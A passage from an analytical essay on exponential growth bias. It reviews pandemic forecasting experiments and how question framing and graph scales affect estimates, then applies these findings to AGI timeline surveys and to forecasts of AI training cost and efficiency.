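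The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7 percent. People who just thought the virus was a minor problem would have guessed too low on all five days. Conservatives' guesses rose more slowly than liberals' and were higher for the first three days.

But the task partly tested people's memory of the news. Someone who remembered roughly how many cases there had been that week, but not the daily figures, might have placed all five guesses near that number. Those guesses would form a flat line even if the person had made no mistake about compounding.

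*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) avoided this problem by giving people the figures. In March 2020, the researchers surveyed 334 MTurk workers in 43 countries. Each participant saw three weekly case counts from an unnamed country (Germany, the United States, France or Spain) and predicted the next two. Accurate predictions could earn a bonus.

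| Phase of the outbreak | Week predicted | Median prediction | Reported cases, average of four countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 521 | 1,540 |
| Early | 5 | 1,081 | 9,189 |
| Later | 4 | 9,500 | 17,450 |
| Later | 5 | 18,000 | 55,934 |

The table makes the error look larger than it was, because one badly hit country can pull up an average but has less effect on a median. The study's main measure is fairer. If N₃ is the last count shown, N the later count and P the prediction, the error is

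(ln N − ln P) / (ln N − ln N₃),

which is the share of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, that the prediction missed. The median error was 0.42 one week ahead and 0.46 two weeks ahead. If cases grew tenfold in a week, someone with an error of 0.42 would have expected them to grow about 3.8-fold. Wagenaar's participants did far worse, since most of them took in only about a fifth of the growth exponent. The median prediction in the pandemic study also curved upwards, though less than the real counts did. This is the partial form of the bias again.

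Some of the error Banerjee and colleagues found may have had another cause. They compared the predictions with what happened later, not with an exponential curve fitted to the three counts, so any later acceleration would also have counted as error. In late March 2020, Fansher, Adkins and colleagues showed Americans five weekly case counts and asked for forecasts up to nine days ahead (*How well do ordinary Americans forecast the growth of COVID-19?*, 2022). The average forecast for 5 April was 270,000, compared with 341,000 reported cases. The forecasts were also substantially wrong when measured against a fitted exponential curve. The researchers excluded 400 of the 1,198 people recruited because they gave impossible answers, mostly by forecasting that a cumulative total would fall. The number of such answers suggests that some participants struggled with more than exponential growth.

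Both studies found that people forecast better from numbers than from graphs. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the three counts as raw numbers or as a graph, and those who saw numbers made smaller errors in both phases of the outbreak. In the March experiment by Fansher and colleagues, people who saw a table forecast an average of 281,000 cases for 5 April. Those who saw a line graph forecast an average of 263,000, which was further from the actual count, but they were more confident.

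Living through the outbreak did not seem to improve people's estimates. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, people in countries with at least 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than people in countries with fewer than 100, with typical errors of about 0.57 and 0.35 respectively. The researchers could not explain the difference, but speculated that it came from optimism or from official messages that the end was near. If so, some people in the harder-hit countries may have expected growth to slow, which is continuation doubt, although nothing in the three counts suggested that it would.

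### Experts and superforecasters

Experts also forecast too few cases. According to UnHerd, experts surveyed on 16 and 17 March expected an average of 20,000 confirmed US cases by 29 March. The actual number was 122,653, and only three of the experts had given a worst-case estimate that high.

Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, compared experts' forecasts with the public's over a longer period. In April 2020 they asked 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers and clinicians, along with 2,086 laypeople, how many people in the UK would die of COVID-19 by the end of the year. The median answer was 30,000 among the experts and 20,000 among the laypeople, but 75,346 people died. The quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test gave a median of 25,000, so skill with numbers helped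 only a little.

These forecasts covered almost nine months, so they depended on lockdowns, reopenings and a possible second wave as well as on compounding. The laypeople greatly underestimated total infections in the UK, at 250,000 compared with roughly 6.4 million, but they overestimated how deadly the virus was. They thought that 50 of every 1,000 infected people worldwide would die, about eleven times the later estimate.

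Superforecasters have a mixed record on the early pandemic. Their forecast of reported cases was close but far too confident. *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19* (Law, 2020) presents as a success their early February prediction that the world would have between 100,000 and 200,000 reported cases by 20 March. The count passed 200,000 a day before that date. But Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* reports that on 20 February the superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance of more than 200,000 cases a month later, and that they saw no reason to change this two weeks afterwards.

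The question writers also seem to have underestimated the growth. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February, when the latest reported count was 2,009 deaths, and asked for the total on 1 June. It closed eleven weeks early, on 15 March, because deaths had passed 5,500, where the top answer range began. Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* adds that investors missed the danger too, since the US stock market reached a record high on 12 February.

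Superforecasters' February 2020 forecasts of worldwide cases are the pandemic's closest test of how they handle exponential growth, but they don't show whether errors came from bias or from doubt that the growth would continue. Most known cases were then in China, where a strict lockdown was slowing the spread. A forecaster could correctly expect China's curve to flatten but still get the world total wrong by missing the smaller outbreaks elsewhere, which were doubling but made up little of that total at the time.

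### Whether the misjudgement changed behaviour

The evidence on behaviour comes from surveys that compare people who made larger and smaller forecasting errors. Banerjee and colleagues asked participants about their handwashing, mask use and other precautions and combined the answers into an index. Participants who missed all of the growth scored about 0.2 standard deviations lower than those who missed none. The result was only weakly significant, and forecasting errors accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences in reported precautions. The errors were somewhat more closely related to attitudes. People who made larger errors were more tolerant of others breaking safety rules and more satisfied with their government.

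In *Predictors of Social Distancing and Mask-Wearing Behavior*, Nikolov, Pape and colleagues (2020) found a similar link in a survey of about 900 people in seven US states, conducted between May and July 2020. They measured distancing by how often people left home, how many of their outings were non-essential and whether they kept six feet from others. People with more exponential growth bias reported less distancing, even after the researchers allowed for income, education, cognitive skills and attitudes to risk. Demographic characteristics, including race and party affiliation, were stronger predictors of distancing. The sample was also far from typical, since nearly four-fifths were women and the average household income was about $116,000.

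Neither study shows that the bias caused people to take fewer precautions, and both research teams say so. Paying little attention to the news might have led people both to forecast badly and to take fewer precautions. All of the precautions were also self-reported, at a time when admitting to carelessness was embarrassing.

Berg and colleagues planned a systematic review that might have given a firmer answer about how much the bias affected behaviour. By February 2022, they had found 11 experiments and one survey. They decided that the methods and outcomes differed too much to combine the results statistically, so they planned a written synthesis, which they expected to submit in June 2023. They do not appear to have published it.

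### What correcting the error did

Experiments give better evidence on attitudes, because the researchers decided at random who received a correction. In their second experiment, Lammers and colleagues told half of the participants that many people wrongly think cases rise at a steady pace, and that US cases were doubling every three days. Everyone then guessed the daily totals from 17 to 23 March. The guesses of those who had read the correction curved upwards more, though still less than the real figures. This group also supported social distancing more.

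In the third experiment, participants forecast the number of US cases. All of them were told the current number and its doubling time of three days. Describing growth by its doubling time already reduces the error, as Schonger and Sele found. Half of the participants estimated only the number of cases 15 days later. The other half first estimated the number after 3, 6, 9 and 12 days, so that each step matched one doubling. Their final estimates were on average 2.73 times as high as the first group's, and they were again more supportive of distancing.

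Lammers and colleagues report the differences in support as P values of 0.019 and 0.024. Such differences would be fairly unlikely by chance, but P values don't measure how large they were. A German replication gives a better idea of their size.

Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, tested 124 political science students in November 2020. Most had probably heard politicians and journalists talk about exponential growth for months, and many had studied mathematics at school recently. The students learned that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and estimated the number on 9 April without a calculator. One group was also advised to double the number every three days and had space to write down the intermediate steps. On average, this group's estimates were 142 percent higher than the other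 group's.

Students who received the advice rated contact restrictions about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale than the others did. The two groups did not differ significantly in their views on closing restaurants, requiring masks or moving some school lessons online. Testing four independent measures gives a nearly one-in-five chance that at least one will look significant by luck. The result for contact restrictions is therefore encouraging but not strong, though it agrees with the American experiments.

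Jäckle and Ettensperger also reanalysed the American data and found signs that 10 to 15 percent of participants had answered carelessly or at random. Random answers in this task tended to be too high, which could have distorted the averages. In the German experiment, only one group received the advice to double, so its higher estimates may reflect that hint rather than a better understanding of growth. Lammers and colleagues' third experiment avoids this problem because both groups knew the doubling time.

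The reason for the higher estimates is uncertain. The participants were forecasting a real epidemic, and some of those who gave a single low estimate may have expected lockdowns to slow it. Working through the steps may have helped people with the arithmetic, or it may have led them to keep doubling and forget their doubts that the growth would continue. Either way, a higher number would probably have increased support for distancing, whether or not it was a good forecast. None of these experiments tracked whether participants later stayed at home more.

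### How the curves bent

In the German experiment, the correct arithmetic gives an inaccurate forecast. Doubling 50,000 five times gives 1.6 million cases by 9 April, but the United States had reported only 506,000 by 10 April. A student who answered 500,000 would have seemed to underestimate exponential growth, but would have been close to the reported number.

The same thing happens to a simple extrapolation from earlier in the month. Banerjee and colleagues note that confirmed US cases rose from 213 on 9 March to 1,678 six days later, doubling about every two days. The table extends those two figures in a straight line and by constant doubling. The reported counts come from Jäckle and Ettensperger, UnHerd, and Fansher and colleagues, which use more than one source of case data.

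| Date in 2020 | Straight line | Constant doubling | Reported US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | 3,400 | 19,000 | about 25,000 |
| 29 March | 5,100 | 207,000 | 122,653 |
| 5 April | 6,800 | 2.3 million | 341,000 |
| 16 April | 9,500 | 101 million | 678,000 |

After two weeks, the constant-doubling forecast was within a factor of two of the reported case count, while the straight-line forecast was 24 times too low. Constant doubling was also much closer than experts' average forecast of 20,000 cases for the same date. By 16 April, it was about 150 times too high and less accurate than the straight line. By 20 April, it would have predicted more cases than there were people in the United States.

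Part of the early rise may reflect more testing. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* explains that missing a constant share of infections does not change the measured growth rate, but that a change in testing or reporting can. The slowdown had causes that epidemiologists understand well. The average number of people whom each infected person infects is roughly

R = R₀ × (1 − c) × (1 − s),

where R₀ is that number at the start of the outbreak, c is the share of risky contacts that people have given up and s is the share of the population that is immune. Cases grow exponentially while R stays constant above 1, and they fall when it drops below 1. If R₀ is 3 and nobody is immune, people have to give up two-thirds of their risky contacts to stop the growth.

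Immunity did little to slow the spread that spring. Even if ten times as many Americans had caught the virus by 10 April as the official count showed, only about 1.5 percent of the population would have been immune, which would lower an R of 3 to about 2.95. Changes in behaviour and policy must have caused nearly all the rest of the slowdown. Such changes can have a large effect: *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Public Health Measures During Infectious Disease Outbreaks* lists one outbreak in which R fell from 14.8 to 1.78 after quarantine, isolation and evacuation.

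Exponential growth can also resume after it has stopped. Germany had a mild first wave and very few cases in the summer of 2020, but infections accelerated in October. Forecasters who had learned in April that exponential growth ends would have needed to revise their expectations again a few months later.

### Forecasts that overshot

Ordinary people stopped forecasting consistently too low once growth in cases slowed. Fansher and colleagues repeated their experiment on 7 April, and the average forecast for 16 April was 752,000 cases, compared with 678,000 reported. About half of the participants still guessed too low, but the average was high because the overestimates were larger than the underestimates. One explanation the researchers offer is that the newer data looked less exponential.

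Published forecasts have missed by much more. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of predictions for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37 percent fell between 50 and 150 percent of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were higher than the final toll. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. The model relied on assumptions about how people would behave once the restrictions ended, rather than simply extending a trend, and Georgians were presumably more careful than assumed.

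Some famous high estimates described what could happen if nothing was done to slow the virus. Early in 2020, researchers warned that up to 2.2 million Americans could die in that case. Governments and the public then did a great deal, partly because of such warnings, so the lower death toll in the following months does not show that the warning was wrong.

People who forecast by judgement can sometimes allow for such changes better than formal models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared the two, one on influenza in the United States and two on COVID-19 in Germany, Poland and the UK. In all three, people tended to predict cases better than the models did, but in the COVID-19 studies the models' combined forecast was better for deaths. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so a model can calculate many of them from cases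 that have already occurred, while new cases depend more on how people will behave.

### What carries over to AI

The pandemic supports Schrittwieser's comparison over short periods. The United States had 1,678 confirmed cases on 15 March and about 300 times as many 26 days later, so knowing that every exponential ends would not have helped forecast the increase.

Over longer periods the two cases differ, because epidemiologists knew what drove the growth, could estimate R and knew that a virus cannot infect more people than there are. AI forecasters have no equally reliable equation for growth and no agreed ceiling. The epidemic also slowed long before nearing its ceiling, when only a percent or two of Americans had been infected. So even if the physical limits on computing are far away, that does not mean growth will continue until it reaches them. Policy, public opposition or a lack of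 money could slow it much earlier.

A rapidly spreading virus frightens people into actions that slow its spread, whereas rapid progress in AI attracts investment, which tends to speed up progress, at least until investors run out of money or governments step in. How quickly the growth in infections slowed is therefore no guide to how soon AI progress will slow.

COVID-19 is also a selective example. People remember it because an outbreak that looked small became enormous, but they have mostly forgotten outbreaks that stayed far below the forecasts. Comparing AI with the 2014 Ebola epidemic could make an equally vivid case for caution about extrapolation.

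## How the form of a question changes the error

Forecasts of AGI are usually dates, but most of the experiments described so far asked for an amount, such as a bank balance or a number of infections. People who badly underestimate how large a growing quantity will become can still estimate fairly well when it will reach a given size. They also do better when they know the doubling time instead of the growth rate. AI forecasters often work with these easier versions of the problem.

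### How many cases, or how many days

The best evidence comes from the Swiss experiment of March 2020. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports how 459 students in four groups judged the same imaginary epidemic, which began with 974 cases. Cases grew by 26 percent a day, or by 9 percent if the country adopted protective measures. Two groups saw these growth rates, and the other two saw the equivalent doubling times of about three and eight days. Within each pair, one group estimated the number of cases after 30 days and the other estimated how long cases would take to reach a million. Everyone received the same fee regardless of accuracy.

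The percentages in the table are the shares of students who underestimated growth, by giving either too few cases or too many days.

| Question | Correct answer | Students who knew the growth rate | Students who knew the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth: cases after 30 days | about 1 million | 90%, median 15,000 | 67%, median 256,000 |
| Fast growth: days to a million cases | 30 | 42%, median 30 | 21%, median 30 |
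| Slow growth: cases after 30 days | about 13,000 | 65%, median 5,000 | 41%, median 15,000 |
| Slow growth: days to a million cases | 80 | 54%, median 90 | 28%, median 80 |

Asking for a time makes any given mistake look smaller, since at 26 percent daily growth a tenfold error in cases corresponds to only ten days. But that cannot explain why fewer students made the mistake at all. Students also don't seem to have used the same mistaken picture of the epidemic for both kinds of question. Their median answer for the time to reach a million cases was 30 days. Steady growth that takes 974 cases to only 15,000 in 30 days would need about 76 days to reach a million, and someone who simply added 253 cases a day would get an answer of almost eleven years.

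Thirty days may have been easy to guess by chance, because "about a month" is a natural answer for someone who has no idea. In the slow epidemic, where the correct answer was 80 days, asking for a time helped much less. Among students who knew only the growth rate, 54 percent underestimated growth when asked for a time, compared with 65 percent otherwise, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

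Most students also overestimated how common the bias was among other participants. In each of the two groups that estimated a time for the fast epidemic, 66 percent believed that most others had given too long a time, but only 42 percent of one group and 21 percent of the other had done so. People who blame a late AGI forecast on exponential growth bias could be making the same mistake about the forecaster.

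### When the growth rate changes

People are even worse at judging the effect of a change in the growth rate, which matters for AI because much of the argument is about whether growth will slow. The Swiss students also estimated how many cases the protective measures would prevent over 30 days. The correct answer was about 986,000, but the median answer was 8,600 among students who were given the growth rates and 82,000 among those who were given the doubling times.

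Schonger and Sele compared these answers with each student's own forecasts for the fast and slow epidemics. Subtracting one forecast from the other should have given the number of cases prevented. Among students who answered the prevention question first, the average estimate was only about 37% of that difference for those who knew the growth rates and about 14% for those who knew the doubling times. The other two groups estimated how long the measures would delay cases reaching a million. The correct answer was about 50 days, and their median answers were 60 and 50.

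This error can make AI forecasts too high as well as too low. A forecaster who calculates the current trend correctly but adjusts for a slowdown by intuition may adjust too little, because she underestimates how much a lower growth rate reduces the eventual level.

### Fitting the students' answers

Levy and Tasoff's parameter *a*, which is 0 for someone who adds simple interest and 1 for someone who compounds correctly, can measure how biased these answers were. In the slow epidemic, the median answer of 5,000 cases was 5.13 times the starting number. With 30 daily periods at 9 percent, the model therefore requires

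(1 + 0.09a)³⁰ + 30 × 0.09 × (1 − a) = 5.13.

The left side is 3.70 when *a* is 0 and 13.27 when *a* is 1. When *a* is 0.5, the compounding part is 3.75 and the simple part is 1.35, which add up to 5.10, or about 4,960 cases. The median answer therefore implies an *a* of about 0.5, close to the median in Levy and Tasoff's American panel.

The same students' median answer for the fast epidemic implies an *a* of only about 0.3. If the model described the students perfectly, the two values would match. The students seem to have neglected more of the compounding when growth was faster, so an *a* from ordinary interest rates may not apply to something that grows as fast as effective compute.

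In Levy and Tasoff's model, people make smaller errors when they think in longer periods, but this explains little of the advantage of doubling times. If someone with an *a* of 0.3 thought in ten doublings instead of 30 daily steps, her answer would rise only from about 15,000 to 20,000. The median answer in the doubling-time group was 256,000.

A simpler explanation is that people can count doublings in their heads. The slow epidemic doubled 3.75 times in 30 days, and a student who rounded this up to four would get 15,584 cases, close to the median of 15,000. For the fast epidemic, 256,000 is exactly 1,000 doubled eight times instead of the correct ten. Some students may have used the right method but lost count, or stopped when the numbers began to look too large.

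### What a logarithmic graph helps with

*The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* reports that the *Washington Post* and Vox published graphs of the 2020 epidemic with linear vertical axes, while the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and the *New York Times* used logarithmic ones. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiples, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and faster growth as a steeper line.

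*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues, 2021) reports an April 2020 test of whether people forecast exponential growth better when a logarithmic scale shows it as a straight line. The researchers explained linear and logarithmic scales to 122 volunteers, then showed them the first 20 days of five imaginary outbreaks, which grew by an average of 31 to 38 percent a day. The volunteers estimated the number of cases on day 30 from 20 graphs, which had either linear or logarithmic axes ending at either 1,000 or 10,000 cases.

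Participants forecast the two slowest outbreaks better from logarithmic graphs, and their average forecast for the slowest was about right. For the three faster outbreaks, they did worst with linear graphs whose axis ended at 10,000, while the other three kinds of graph gave broadly similar results. The long axis resembled that of a chart showing a small outbreak beside a much larger one. On a linear scale, a long axis makes early growth look almost flat, and a linear chart of AI progress that extends to an AGI threshold would have the same problem. Hutzler and colleagues found that the length of the axis made no difference on logarithmic graphs.

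Logarithmic graphs make values harder to read. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave language and computer science students a graph of daily cases in three countries, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. One question asked for the number of cases on a particular day. With the linear axis, 86 percent answered correctly, compared with 42 percent with the logarithmic one. On the logarithmic graph, the point lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, where the value is about 300, but many students chose 500. Another question asked in which of two periods cases had risen more. With the linear axis, 95 percent answered correctly, compared with 42 percent with the logarithmic one.

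The results reversed when the students made predictions. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96 percent of students using the logarithmic graph answered correctly, compared with 60 percent using the linear one. The students also predicted the third country's number of cases on day 10, for which the correct answer was 640. Language students using the linear graph predicted 282 on average, and computer science students using it predicted 414. Students using the logarithmic graph predicted too many.

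Other studies disagree about whether logarithmic graphs help. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite one in which people shown a logarithmic scale were worse at describing and predicting growth, and another in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs with linear axes more accurately. The effect on opinions is also unclear, since *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found that the scale did not change people's support for confinement.

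A forecaster who uses a logarithmic chart of AI progress is therefore less likely to miss the growth but may misread the levels. For example, she may read the point halfway between one hour and ten hours as five and a half hours, when it is about three. She may also forecast too high. Ciccione and colleagues found such overestimates with perfectly smooth curves but not with noisy data, so the risk may be smaller for AI benchmarks, whose results are noisy.

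### One AI trend, two questions

METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, the length of tasks a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR describes the trend by its doubling time, and charts of it often have a logarithmic axis. Doubling times and logarithmic axes each reduced the bias in at least some of the experiments. Growth in effective compute is harder to judge by intuition because people usually describe it as a growth rate, such as 15x per year.

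The eighth wave of the LEAP survey asked about METR's trend in two ways: how long the time horizon would be by a given date, and when it would reach a given length. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports each group's median forecast for the end of 2026 and the year in which the group expected the horizon to reach eight hours. The two middle columns of the table continue the growth each group forecast from April to December, first by repeating the same factor and then by repeating the same amount.

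| Group | End of 2026 | Eight hours if growth compounds | Eight hours if growth is linear | Group's own date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

Here the date question produced the more pessimistic answers, unlike in the Swiss experiment. The experts and the public gave dates later than even linear growth from their own forecasts for 2026 would imply, so linearization alone cannot explain their answers. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Group medians cannot show which explanation is right, because they do not show how each person answered both questions. The superforecasters' date fits either linear growth or slightly slowing exponential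 growth, which are still close together after a roughly fivefold rise.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers' forecast dates can shift with the form of the question, even when neither version mentions growth. Half of the respondents name the years by which an event has a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. The others are given future dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years away, and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by each. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, call the two versions logically equivalent, except that they sample different points on a forecaster's probability curve.

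Researchers who name years consistently expect AI to arrive sooner than those who name probabilities. In the 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, a regression suggests that they expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 29 percent fewer years. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues found a 57 percent difference in a 2019 survey of a similar population. When their analysis included both demographics and survey features, the form of the question was the only significant predictor of how soon people expected human-level AI.

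In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers who were asked to name years gave a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those who were asked for probabilities put the 50 percent point 34 years away, in about 2057. The published forecast of 2047 gives both versions of the question equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate.

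People who feel unsure may give low probabilities when asked how likely the event is by a given year. When asked for the year by which the event has a 50 percent chance of happening, they have to name one however unsure they are. Exponential growth bias is not an obvious cause of the difference, since both versions ask about the same event and neither requires compounding.

The gap between the forecast dates for automating every task and every occupation was even larger in the AI Impacts surveys, at more than 60 years in each of 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues cannot explain it, but they note that respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before forecasting when all occupations would be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may make full automation seem further away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026)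 lists such framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

These effects also make AGI dates harder to compare across surveys. LEAP asked its panel for a year, on the assumption that AGI would arrive before 2100. AI Impacts' December 2024 date of 2042 would probably have been earlier if it had asked only for years, assuming it again averaged the two versions of its question. The difference between the two surveys' dates may therefore understate how much sooner AI Impacts' respondents expect such systems.

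### What a date implies about growth

An AGI date implies a growth rate once a forecaster assumes how much growth AGI requires. Suppose again that it requires a millionfold rise in effective compute, which now grows 15x a year. Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047, 21 years after the survey. A millionfold rise over 21 years means growth of 1,000,000^(1/21), or about 1.9x a year. At that rate, effective compute would double about once a year, instead of every three months as it does now.

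The table shows how long different forecasters would expect to wait for the same millionfold rise.

| How the forecaster reasons | Years to a millionfold rise |
|---|---|
| Compounds 15x growth correctly | 5.1 |
| Has *a* = 0.5 and thinks in years | 6.6 |
| Has *a* = 0.5 and thinks in months | 9.7 |
| Has *a* = 0.3 and thinks in years | 8.4 |
| Has *a* = 0.3 and thinks in months | 15.7 |
| Expects 15x growth for three years, then about 1.4x | 21 |
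| Adds 14 times today's level each year | more than 71,000 |

Under these assumptions, a bias of ordinary size would produce a date earlier than 2047, and full linearization would produce a much later one. To get a wait of 21 years from bias alone, a forecaster would need an *a* of about 0.07 when thinking in years or 0.22 when thinking in months. The Swiss students' *a* of 0.3 for fast growth, applied month by month, would account for about two-thirds of the delay beyond 5.1 years. A strong partial bias is therefore possible, but a forecaster who compounds perfectly and expects growth to slow after three years would arrive at the same date.

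The estimate also depends on how much growth AGI is assumed to require. If AGI needed a trillionfold rise, someone who correctly compounded growth of 15x a year would still expect to wait 10.2 years, and a date 21 years away would imply growth of 3.7x a year instead of 1.9x. So part of what looks like bias or doubt about the trend could instead be a belief that AGI is harder to build.

A plausible date is also weaker evidence of good arithmetic than it seems. In the fast epidemic, simple addition gives about 8,600 cases after 30 days, fairly close to the students' median answer of 15,000. Addition also implies a time of eleven years, but students who estimated a time gave a median of 30 days. AI forecasters might give sensible dates for AGI while badly underestimating effective compute in 2031. A survey could check this by asking the same people for both estimates, along with the growth rate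 they expect in each year.

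## What forecasters predicted for training cost and efficiency, and why

The XPT, held in 2022, was close to such a survey. It asked the same people about AGI and about the quantities that determine effective compute: spending on the largest training run, the price of computing hardware and the efficiency of training methods. Its records also include the reasons that their teams wrote down.

Superforecasters expected efficiency to keep compounding at close to its past rate, but their forecasts of training cost rose by about the same number of dollars each year. A single training run in 2025 probably cost more than they had forecast for 2050.

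### Forecasts of the costliest training run

Forecasters in the tournament predicted how much would be spent on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives a median of $35 million for 2024 among the roughly 31 superforecasters who answered, and $100 million for 2030. Each forecaster also gave a 95th percentile, an amount they thought spending had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. For 2030, the median of those answers was $250 million.

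The 2050 figures in the table follow from the growth rates Hadshar calculated. The starting figure of $10 million is one team's estimate of what the largest runs had cost in recent years.

| By the end of | Median forecast | Average rise per year since the previous figure | Average growth per year | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (tournament closes) | about $10 million | | | |
| 2024 | $35 million | $12 million | 78% | $70 million |
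| 2030 | $100 million | $11 million | 19% | $250 million |
| 2050 | about $300 million | $10 million | 6% | about $1 billion |

The medians lie almost on a straight line, which is roughly what exponential growth bias would produce. But forecasters may instead have chosen round multiples of the present cost, which can fall on a line by chance. The medians are about 3.5, 10 and 30 times that cost, and one team explained that the lower forecasts, including its own median, came from applying "a modest multiplier" to what projects already cost.

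The forecasters were not just extending past dollar increases either. *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the cloud provider Lambda put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at over $4.6 million. Reaching $10 million two years later meant a rise of less than $3 million a year. Adding that amount every year would give only about $32 million for 2030 and $86 million for 2050.

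The XPT's experts gave a higher median for 2024, $60 million, according to Hadshar. This group includes experts of all kinds because only five or six AI specialists answered. The experts expected spending to grow 5.7 to 19.5 percent a year from 2024 to 2050, compared with 6.4 to 11 percent for the superforecasters. The experts had started with much higher cost forecasts and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs slightly.

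### What the largest runs have cost

Companies rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so researchers estimate it by multiplying the hours of chip time by a price. That price can be the rent a cloud provider would charge, or the cost of electricity plus the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates based on rent were about twice as high on average, so a single figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

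Epoch AI estimated the training cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million by both methods, based on xAI's rather vague statements about its chip use. The figures below for PaLM, Llama 3.1 and Gemini Ultra, and the higher one for GPT-4, come from AgentWiki, a secondary compilation that is less reliable.

| Model | Year | Estimated training cost | Latest superforecaster median it exceeded |
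|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | $4.6 million | none |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | $12 million | none |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | $50 million to $79 million | 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | $170 million | 2030 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | 2024 | $191 million | 2030 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | $490 million | 2050 |

Even if the true costs of the two 2024 models were half these estimates, each would have cost more than twice the median forecast of $35 million. Grok 4 cost nearly twice the 95th percentile forecast for 2030, five years before that date. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the record training cost up to July 2026 was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. That is still below the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2050, about $1 billion, but the record would pass it by 2027 if costs kept growing 2.4x a year,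 the rate that Cottier and colleagues measured from 2016 onwards.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, so someone had probably exceeded the median forecast for 2024 by about the time the tournament closed that October. The forecasters could not have known this, because OpenAI did not release the model until March 2023, but they could have allowed for secret runs. The question covered unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, had argued in 2020 that the largest unreleased models were probably two to eight times as big as the largest published one. Hadshar notes that the forecasters did not highlight this possibility.

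### Forecasts of efficiency

For the efficiency question, forecasters predicted by what factor training efficiency in image recognition would have improved by 2024 and by 2030. The baseline was AlexNet, a 2012 model that classified photographs from a collection called ImageNet. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found that a 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to perform as well, which meant that the compute required had halved about every 16 months.

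One team calculated where this trend led. A 44-fold gain in seven years is 44^(1/7), or about 1.7x a year, and the team applied that rate from 2020:

44 × 44^(4/7) ≈ 382 by 2024, and 44 × 44^(10/7) ≈ 9,768 by 2030.

The compounding is right, but the 44-fold figure dated from May 2019. Counting from then would have given about 900 and 23,000.

The superforecasters' medians imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or about 19 months, between 2024 and 2030. Efficiency would improve about 13-fold over that period, compared with 26-fold in the team's extrapolation. Someone who expected the latest yearly gain to repeat would have forecast less than a doubling. The superforecasters therefore expected the trend to continue somewhat more slowly, and did not linearize it.

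Their teams gave several reasons for expecting a slowdown. OpenAI had set up a public leaderboard for efficiency, but nobody had submitted an entry. Researchers seemed more interested in accuracy and in very large models. Gains had also been irregular, with long gaps between them. One team thought that image classifiers would eventually become good enough for developers to stop improving them, but could not say when. It concluded that "stagnation may be just as plausible as further exponential growth", an explicit example of continuation doubt.

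Another team's reason is harder to classify. It wrote that "a rate of 44X is often very hard to sustain" and that such levels usually revert to the mean. But 44x was the total gain over seven years, and the annual rate was only 1.7x. Reversion to the mean is reasonable to expect after an unusually good year, but less so when the rate is already an average over seven years. The team may have understood this and written loosely. It may also have distrusted the trend partly because the compounded total looked so large, in which case intuition interfered with a correct calculation.

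Research published after the tournament closed suggests that even the extrapolators were too cautious. In December 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of image recognition was halving every nine months. At that rate, efficiency would improve 256-fold in six years.

### Forecasts of chip prices

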